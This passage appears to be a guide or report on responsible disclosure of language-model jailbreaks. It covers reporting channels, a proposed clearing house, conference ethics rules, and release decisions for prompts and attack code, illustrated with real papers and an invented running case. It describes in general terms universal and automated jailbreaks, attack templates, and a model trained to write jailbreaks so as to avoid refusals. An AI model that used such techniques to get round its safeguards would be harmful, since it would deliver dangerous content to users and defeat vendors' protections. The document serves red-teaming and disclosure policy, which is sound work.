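Researchers should normally report these findings to a technical body such as CAISI or UK AISI, not to a politician. These institutes can test a claim before anyone acts on it, and they work with vendors, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. In the Fable 5 case, the finding reached a cabinet secretary within two days of the model's release, and an export ban followed a day later.

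The report should describe what the researchers tested, when the vendor learned of the problem, and how weaker models responded to the same requests. In June, that comparison came mainly from Anthropic, and the administration had little reason to trust its account. The researchers should also declare any financial interest in the vendor or its competitors.

Unless there is an immediate danger, researchers should give the vendor a few days to respond before contacting the government. They should also tell the vendor that they plan to make that contact. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials itself about significant jailbreaks and to have staff monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, so a researcher can ask whether it has already notified them. Harsh responses could make companies less open. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the export controls could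 discourage AI companies from being transparent with the government.

### Withholding a jailbreak that affects everyone

Jailbreakers who distrust the official channels often post their findings on social media. Pliny did this in June 2026 with his disputed results against Fable 5. SecurityWeek says the results included material on explosives and psychological manipulation. In July, he claimed to have found a universal jailbreak but withheld it.

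The LessWrong post also withheld a universal jailbreak. Its author worried that even a general description might let a criminal rebuild it, and that naming the most vulnerable models might point attackers towards them. But other people had already published every component, and public results might push vendors to improve. The author published the success rates and a general description, and wrote a private report for AI companies and government institutes that asked for it.

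Withholding the prompt keeps people from copying it but does not stop attackers who find the same weakness themselves, so responsible disclosure also requires telling the companies affected. Starting in September 2025, the author reported the jailbreak wherever a channel existed, but could not find one at every company. Later Grok models resisted the jailbreak much better, though the author still did not know whether their maker had deliberately fixed it. Outsiders also have trouble checking a withheld jailbreak, and a false claim can get as much attention as a true one.

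### How a clearing house would work

A clearing house is a central organisation that receives reports and passes them to everyone who needs them. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed one under the name Disclosure Coordination Center. Barton-Cooper and Gleave set out a fuller version for jailbreaks, which would work like this:

1. A researcher submits the jailbreak at any time of year. The clearing house checks who the researcher is and asks for an NDA that covers the prompts and harmful outputs but allows a general account later.
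2. Outside specialists check the answers, and the clearing house grades the jailbreak on a scale that the leading vendors helped to write.
3. The clearing house tells every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under one embargo.
4. The vendors repair their models and share what works. The clearing house can securely store examples for training their filters.
5. After the embargo, the clearing house helps the researcher publish with credit and pays a bounty from the vendors' money. It also publishes figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

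This would deal with most of the problems above. The researcher would file one report, no vendor's NDA could keep it from other vendors, and officials would receive a severity grade with the finding. A grade might not have changed the government's decision about Fable 5, but Anthropic would not have been the main source of reassurance about its own model.

Parts of this system already exist. FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built with advice from 49 experts, lets researchers report a flaw to several recipients with one form. The researcher states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the tool shows which authorities to contact and does not send the report. Otherwise, the researcher fills in at least six fields and chooses recipients from a list of vendors,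 government agencies and flaw databases. The tool then sends them all a report in a standard machine-readable format.

CERT/CC, one of the organisations that FLARE-AI connects to, can then contact vendors and agree a publication date. FLARE-AI itself does not check whether a jailbreak works. It was at an early stage and delivered reports to only a few organisations when *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its release on 1 July.

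| Existing part | What it can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Send one report to many organisations | No checking, grading or embargo |
| CERT/CC | Coordinate vendors and publish a warning | No power to make a vendor fix anything |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Let member companies share jailbreak data and defences | Researchers and non-members have no direct part in it |
| US government clearing house | Bring government agencies together on cybersecurity vulnerabilities | Its place in jailbreak reporting is still unclear |

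The Frontier Model Forum's agreement could spread a defence quickly among some of the largest vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use it heavily and to publish how often they do. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the companies use the agreement often or hardly at all.

The US clearing house comes from section 2(d) of President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to take part in it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible parts of the same reporting process. The clearing house is for cybersecurity, so it may be a suitable place to report a jailbreak that helps people break into networks, but probably not one that produces scams or harassment.

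### Objections to a clearing house

The most worrying objection is that a clearing house would hold a collection of working jailbreaks for many models. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store could attract attackers. Their own tool avoids this by keeping no copies of reports, but an organisation that grades jailbreaks has to hold them at least temporarily. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's idea of hosting examples for training filters would mean holding more jailbreaks for longer. The clearing house could reduce the danger by storing prompts separately from the harmful answers and deleting the answers after grading. It would still need much better security than most nonprofits have.

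A clearing house might also be slow, because few specialists can judge an answer about biological weapons and every extra vendor adds messages and delays. In the Fable 5 case, the government acted about a day after Jassy's call, so a clearing house that took a week to grade the report would have been too late to affect that action. It could avoid the worst delays by notifying vendors as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak worked, and grading the severity afterwards.

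Vendors would be free to ignore a clearing house, at least at first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave admit that FLARE-AI depends on companies choosing to engage, and a vendor that never answers safety emails may not answer a clearing house either. Publishing repair times would embarrass some companies into responding, but it would have less effect on the maker of an open-weight model who has already moved on to the next version. Laws could require a response, but a legal deadline for fixing a jailbreak would be hard to enforce because nobody can say exactly when one is fixed.

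Keeping criminals out also conflicts with letting unconventional researchers in. A clearing house that checks identities might turn away someone like Pliny, who works under a pseudonym. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports. It seems best to accept reports from anyone, since anonymity doesn't make a warning less useful, and to check identities only before paying a bounty or sharing other people's findings.

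These objections are good reasons to start small, perhaps with jailbreaks that affect at least two vendors. Separate reporting works worst for those jailbreaks, and there would be fewer dangerous files to protect.

### The shared jailbreak in the running case

In the invented running case, the three researchers compare their saved results before sending the January reports. Most of the jailbreaks work on only one model, but the tool has found one separately on vendor A's model, vendor B's model and the open-weight model. It works on 31 of the 200 requests for vendor A, 36 for vendor B and 70 for the open-weight model. The researchers use attempts left over from the agreed limit to try it on 20 requests with vendor C's model, and it fails every time. It could still work on about one request in seven there, so they mention it in vendor C's report too.

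Vendor A's researcher programme has a confidentiality clause, but before joining, the team obtained an exception that lets it warn other affected vendors. Without the exception, the team could still have told vendor B what it found when testing vendor B's model, but not that another company had the same problem. In its reports, the team states that the jailbreak also works on at least one other vendor's model, without naming the vendor or giving its results.

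When vendor A introduces its filter on 9 February, it wants to publish a blog post about the attack. Vendor B is still vulnerable, so the team asks vendor A to leave out how the jailbreak works until everyone publishes. Vendor A is a little reluctant because it had hoped to get credit for a quick fix, but it agrees. When vendor B receives its 30-day extension, the new date also applies to vendor A's results.

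The open-weight model's maker replies that it will use the report to train its next version, due in the summer. The team also writes to seven companies that host the current version, offering the filter it built for its own experiments. The filter blocks the shared jailbreak on 61 of the 70 requests and wrongly blocks 4 of 200 harmless ones. Four companies add it, two say their own filters already work, and one does not reply. The researchers do not extend the embargo for that company, since its customers can move to another host and the paper will contain no prompts.

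After the registered letter to vendor C goes unanswered, the team asks a coordination centre to try, but the centre has no success either. The researchers see no reason to contact a national security agency about scam messages and insults. But the bank fraud investigator who reviewed the project thinks the police fraud unit would want to know which kinds of scam the models wrote most convincingly. A week before publication, the team sends the unit a one-page summary that leaves out the prompts.

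## Deciding what to publish and whether to release the tool

A jailbreak paper can help attackers even if it contains no working prompts, but if it withholds too much, nobody can check its results. A jailbreak project produces several kinds of material, and researchers should decide separately whether to release each one.

| Material | What defenders gain | What other researchers gain | What attackers gain |
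|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that a model has a weakness | A reason to add a filter or switch models | A problem to study | Very little, since they already assume it |
| Success rates | A way to compare models and check fixes | Figures to test and build on | A hint about which model to try first |
| A general description of the method | A start on blocking the whole class of attacks | Enough for a skilled team to attempt a replication | A head start, if they are skilled |
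| Exact prompts | Test cases for a fix | A direct check, until the vendor changes the model | A working attack that needs no skill |
| Model outputs | Evidence of how serious the failure was | A check on the grading | Possibly the harmful information itself |
| Working code | New tests after every fix | Full replication and new experiments | New jailbreaks after every fix |

The danger increases roughly from top to bottom, but the subject can matter more than the kind of material. A prompt that produces insults is less dangerous than a general description of a jailbreak that helps with weapons.

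Exact prompts are less useful to science than they seem, because hosted models change and a prompt that fails a year later does not show that the original result was wrong. Other researchers often learn more from the model version, the number of attempts and how graders counted successes, and those details help an attacker very little.

Code is the hardest case because researchers and attackers both want to run it on next year's models.

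### Releasing only part of the work

Researchers can also release material late, in part, or only to certain people. Delaying release works well for prompts but much less well for a search tool.

Sharing material only on request keeps it from casual users but lets serious critics examine it. However, a stranger without a university address may be refused, and any approved copy can leak.

Harmless examples show readers what a failure looks like, but they protect nobody if the researchers also publish the code that produced them. It is often better to release the grading program and a table of scores but withhold the code that finds jailbreaks. Outsiders can then check for counting mistakes, which can easily change a paper's main result.

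Failure First, a research project that tests AI models by attacking them, has proposed a five-tier protocol for deciding how much to disclose. The project argues that existing rules for research with both good and harmful uses don't fit AI attacks well, partly because the attacks take few resources to reproduce.

### The 2023 decision to release everything

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues, described a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. The jailbreaks it found using open-weight models often worked on hosted models too. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of slides by Wang, Zou and colleagues, gives success rates of 87% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-4, but only 2% for Claude 2.

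They told the vendors of the hosted models before publication. Then they released the paper, the code and some of the prompts.

They argued that the method was simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would have discovered it. Hand-made jailbreaks were already widespread, so they expected the release to add little harm "for the time being". They also wanted to warn people before vendors gave models more autonomy. In the slides, Wang and colleagues wrote that a chatbot saying mean things "isn't that harmful at this point", but that autonomous agents relying on such models would be much scarier.

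The comparison with hand-made jailbreaks is the weakest part of this case. The paper's main claim was that its jailbreaks differed from these because a program could produce a virtually unlimited number of them. TechTalks' *Why universal adversarial attacks against LLMs are cause for concern* (2023) made the same contrast, describing most earlier jailbreaks as brittle and dependent on human ingenuity. If automation was that big a change, releasing the program could have added more than a little harm.

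A more convincing argument for release is that a dedicated team would have found the method anyway, but this applies only to attackers with such a team. Public code also helps people who could never have written it.

Telling the vendors first also dealt with only part of the problem. Zou and colleagues expected the published prompts to stop working, but admitted that it was unclear how to fix the underlying weakness, or whether anyone could. At least one prompt still worked after the paper came out. Willison tried it on ChatGPT and reported the result in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a short blog post about the paper. The paper's ethics statement does not say when the vendors were warned, so readers cannot tell how long they had to prepare.

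The project's website showed only examples the researchers considered relatively harmless. This was sensible for a page anyone might open, but it did little to prevent misuse because the code was also public.

The researchers did fairly well on integrity. They admitted that their work could help people generate harmful content, explained why they were releasing it anyway, and named their funders, which included US defence agencies. Readers who disagree with the decision can identify the part of the argument they reject.

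*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a later paper, describes the method as one of the most popular automated jailbreaks. The project announced a faster and easier version in August 2024, according to a copy of its update log on the software directory Ecosyste.ms. The list of harmful requests that came with the original paper also became a common benchmark, and Owiredu-Ashley used it as part of the training data for a model that writes jailbreaks.

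The release gave defenders a standard test, and it gave people building attack tools a starting point and some training data. This doesn't show how much the release helped criminals, and another team might well have published something similar soon after.

The release seems defensible for 2023, when a jailbroken chatbot could do little except produce text. The reasons for it are much weaker today because models now browse the web and write and run code. Zou and colleagues said this change would make the risks more substantial.

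### What recent papers disclose

Owiredu-Ashley was more cautious in *ADVERSA*, withholding the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the five test tasks. Owiredu-Ashley did not warn any vendors before publication, because the paper identified no new technical vulnerability and earlier work had already described the general approach.

This explanation is candid, and readers can check it against the earlier work, but it is a poor reason for not writing to the vendors. They may have known about the general approach without knowing that their current models still gave complete, usable answers to it, and three emails would have been enough to tell them.

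The bigger problem is that the paper's release includes the model trained to write jailbreaks. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, and Owiredu-Ashley built the new model to avoid those refusals. Withholding a few old prompts does little if anyone can use the released model to write more. ACM's invented case about Quinn's medical data contains the same mistake.

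*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* did more for vendors, sending reports to four of them before submission. It also released its code and a library of attack templates that it called "desensitized", with a placeholder wherever a harmful request would go.

That description is too generous. An attacker already knows what harmful request to make but needs a way to get it past the safeguards, and the template supplies one. The release also includes a set of harmful requests and a quick-start script. The researchers were more careful with the models' answers, which they put in an encrypted archive for reviewers.

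They also say they strictly followed the vendors' terms of service. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, so this claim needs an explanation, such as special permission from the company.

Many ethics statements are much shorter. They typically acknowledge that someone could misuse the method, then say that the work is meant to expose weaknesses and strengthen defences. These statements may be sincere, but they contain nothing that readers can check.

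*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), the nearest thing to a systematic count, surveyed research on attacks and defences for language technology to see whether papers followed ethical practices from cybersecurity. It found that neither minimising harm nor responsible disclosure was widespread, and its abstract calls the gaps "alarming". But the survey covers the whole field, so papers on jailbreak tools could be better or worse than average. Some teams may also have told vendors without mentioning it in their papers.

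### What the conferences require

Conferences can require better statements because researchers need conferences to publish their work. The table compares the current rules of four venues. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) are leading security conferences. NeurIPS is a major machine learning conference, and ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for language technology conferences.

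| Venue | Ethics statement | Telling vendors | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Optional but strongly encouraged | No set deadline | Authors must share them or explain why they cannot |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Compulsory | By the rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions | Strongly encouraged |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Compulsory checklist | Authors should follow the system owner's procedures | Authors must give enough information to reproduce the results |
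| ACL Rolling Review | Compulsory checklist | No question about it | Authors answer questions about licences and intended use |

USENIX deals most directly with the conflict between replication and safety. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to publish code or data, but asks authors to show the material to reviewers confidentially if they can. For the 2026 conference, USENIX said authors might withhold zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the vendor does not yet know about, but still expected them to share everything else. A jailbreak team could likewise withhold its prompts and publish its grading code.

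USENIX also lets authors delay publishing an accepted paper until the conference opens. For a paper accepted in the first round of the 2027 conference, that could add almost seven months, which might give a slow vendor enough time to finish its fix.

USENIX has changed its ethics rules repeatedly. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that it made ethics sections compulsory in 2025 and then rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the sections were missing. For 2026, authors had to declare that their plans after publication were also ethical, according to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*. The 2027 rules make the ethics section optional again, but the committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

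There is a reasonable argument for making the ethics section optional again. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, several of whom warned that too many rules would lead people to comply only as a formality, for example by having an LLM write their ethics section. Others complained that the rules were complex and differed between conferences. A short list of factual questions would probably be harder to fake than an essay about ethics.

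The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expects authors to report vulnerabilities to vendors before submitting a paper, or to explain why they have not. They must report them by the rebuttal deadline, when authors answer the reviewers' questions. Reviewers can mark a paper down if vendors were not told. Papers that present new attack tools should also discuss how people could use them for harm. The rules cover any kind of vulnerability in a deployed system, which appears to include jailbreaks. One weakness is that a vendor who first hears of a problem at the rebuttal deadline may get much less than 90 days before the paper appears.

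The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy strongly encourages authors to share their code but does not require it, so a team with a dangerous tool can keep it private.

The NeurIPS (2026) code of ethics leaves more to the vendor by instructing researchers who expose a security vulnerability to follow "the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This works if the procedures are reasonable, but many vendors' procedures exclude jailbreaks, and some bounties forbid researchers to discuss them even after a fix. Read literally, the rule could let a vendor decide what appears in a paper about its own failures. A better rule would be to notify the vendor and then wait a reasonable, fixed period before publishing.

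NeurIPS does not require public code, since it lists a description of the code as one way to make a result reproducible. It asks for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. This is weak protection for a jailbreak tool, because someone planning a crime would agree anyway. When reviewers flag a paper, ethics reviewers give a second opinion, but the main committee decides whether to accept it.

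ACL Rolling Review asks authors about potential risks and gives adversarial attacks as one example. It suggests restricting release and publishing a defence alongside an attack, but does not ask whether the authors told any vendors. Authors can answer "no" to a question if they justify the answer.

Reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review, but possible misuse may not be enough reason to do so. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, for example, a dataset on a sensitive topic does not need a full ethics review just because someone could misuse it. This is sensible, as ethics reviewers would otherwise have to read a huge number of papers. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* still list potential misuse as an issue to consider under the duty to avoid harm. If the checklist also asked "Which vendors did you tell, and when?", authors could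 answer in a minute.

Conference rules can encourage good habits, but they can't replace a review before the project starts. USENIX and IEEE S&P both let authors post a paper online while it is under review, and no conference can stop someone from posting code without submitting a paper. Thousands of people may have a copy by the time an ethics committee objects.

### Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

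There is good evidence that disclosing flaws in ordinary software helps both defenders and attackers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that public disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) studied flaws that attackers had exploited in secret and found that the number of attacks increased after disclosure, in some cases by a factor of 100,000.

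Whether publication helps overall therefore depends on how quickly people install the patch, and a jailbreak may never get a complete one.

The evidence on jailbreaks is much thinner. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts people had shared online over about a year. Five of them succeeded around 95% of the time on the versions of ChatGPT the researchers tested, and the oldest of those five had been online for more than 240 days. Vendors could have copied that prompt at any time, so publicity alone evidently did not produce a quick fix. Models and filters have improved since then, and vendors may now watch jailbreak forums more closely.

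Private reports can fail too. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told vendors that hidden characters could disrupt several commercial language systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the vendors did not fix the problem at the time. Piao and colleagues also found that vendors tended to clarify their policies on AI flaws only after academics had studied the problems and real incidents had occurred. This suggests published research can influence vendors, but they might have changed their policies anyway.

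A better test would compare similar jailbreaks that researchers published in different amounts of detail. Vendors could do this fairly easily, because they can see how many customers try a jailbreak before and after it is published. If they released those figures, researchers would no longer have to guess how many attackers read their papers.

A headline that a leading model failed half of a paper's tests embarrasses the vendor and puts pressure on it, whether or not the prompts are public. Attackers benefit mostly from the prompts and the code, so researchers can get much of the benefit of publication while withholding the most dangerous material.

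### The case for releasing the code

A supporter of open release could reply that this underestimates the harm of secrecy. Serious attackers already have tools, and FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for one leading model at $58 with its own toolkit. Researchers who keep code private instead hinder small companies, students and independent critics who want to test the models they depend on.

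Private code also makes mistakes harder to find. Automatic graders can badly miscount successful attacks, and readers can't check whether a team caught such errors if it never shares its code. If only vendors and a few well-known laboratories have access, the public must rely on the people with the most to lose from bad results. Public tools can also become routine tests, as Garak and PyRIT have, which leaves vendors no excuse for failing them.

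These are good arguments for giving the tool to many people, but not necessarily to everyone. A hundred research groups can find errors in a program and keep vendors under pressure. Releasing it publicly would add some useful testers, but also fraudsters who couldn't have built the tool themselves. FAR.AI's low price assumes the attacker has a toolkit, so it is partly a reason for caution about releasing one.

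When researchers are unsure how much a tool would help attackers, it is usually better to wait, because they can still release it later but can't undo a release.

Delaying release also has drawbacks, and a team can easily let a temporary restriction become permanent. If an equally good tool becomes public, keeping the first one private only inconveniences honest users. Researchers should therefore say in advance what would persuade them to release the code and when they will next review the decision.

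Researchers should limit their claims to what others can check. A team that keeps its code private can report that its tool found new jailbreaks for a certain number of requests after one vendor's fix, but it should not claim that vendors' fixes don't work, because outsiders can't test such a broad claim.

For some tools, immediate public release is the right choice. A program that only tests whether a model reveals an invented password is unlikely to hurt anyone, and a small improvement to a popular public tool may give attackers almost nothing new. Releasing a search tool that works on leading hosted models and lets users choose any subject requires a much stronger justification.

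### The release plan in the running case

The hypothetical team plans to publish its paper on 12 May 2027, but the three researchers initially disagree about what to release with it. One wants to release everything except the prompts, because the tests covered only scams, insults and minor cyber misuse. The other two point out that the search program isn't limited to those topics.

They settle on this plan:

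| Item | Who can have it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The names of the vulnerable models and the dates of the reports | Everyone | 12 May 2027 |
| Success rates, numbers of attempts and grading errors | Everyone | 12 May 2027 |
| A general description of the method | Everyone | 12 May 2027 |
| The grading code and all the scores | Everyone | 12 May 2027 |
| One redacted answer for each harm area | Everyone | 12 May 2027 |
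| The filter for the open-weight model | Everyone; hosting companies already have the offer | 12 May 2027 |
| Exact prompts | Each vendor, for its own model, once it names a contact | From January 2027, with no public release |
| Full answers | The two graders, and the outside reviewers for their own fields | Until 12 November 2027; the outside researcher keeps a small sample until 12 May 2030 |
| The search program | Vendors A and B, for tests on their own models | 14 June 2027 |
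| The search program | Other research teams, on request | 1 October 2027 |
| The search program | Everyone, if it passes a review | First review on 12 May 2028 |

The general description takes the longest to write. To test how much it reveals, the outside security researcher shows a draft to a graduate student who has not worked on the project. Within an afternoon, the student gets a similar jailbreak to work on the open-weight model. The team removes two sentences and repeats the test with a different student, who cannot get one to work in two days. An expert attacker might still succeed, but the paper no longer works as a set of instructions.

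Publishing the filter could help attackers look for ways around it. The team releases it anyway because many businesses run their own copies of the open-weight model, and the researchers have no other way to reach them.

Vendors A and B can use the search program to test each new fix without waiting for the team. They must agree not to pass it on or use it against competitors. Vendor C can have it on the same terms if it responds.

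One of the researchers and the outside security researcher will decide together which other research teams get access. Applicants must explain which models they want to test and show that they have permission, but they do not need a university post. The team will publish the number of requests and refusals each year so that people can check whether "available on request" is true in practice.

At the 2028 review, the team will compare its program with the best free tool on an open-weight model. If the free tool finds new jailbreaks about as quickly as the team's program after a fix, and both outside reviewers agree, the team will release the code. Otherwise, it will repeat the comparison a year later.

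The researchers also plan to submit the paper to a security conference. If its rules resemble USENIX's, they will have to share files through anonymous links that do not track who opens them. This protects reviewers' identities, but the team could not tell who had downloaded the search program. So they decide to upload only the grading code and the scores. They will also ask the conference chairs whether reviewers can choose ten new test requests for the team to run, within the subject limits set at the start.

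In the ethics statement, the team names its funder, gives the date of every report to a vendor, and includes the ethics board's reply that the project needed no approval. The team also states that vendor C's model was still vulnerable in early May, and that the search program could probably find jailbreaks for more dangerous subjects than the ones in the paper. The researchers replace the last sentence of the first draft, in which they hoped the work would make AI safer, with the table of release dates.
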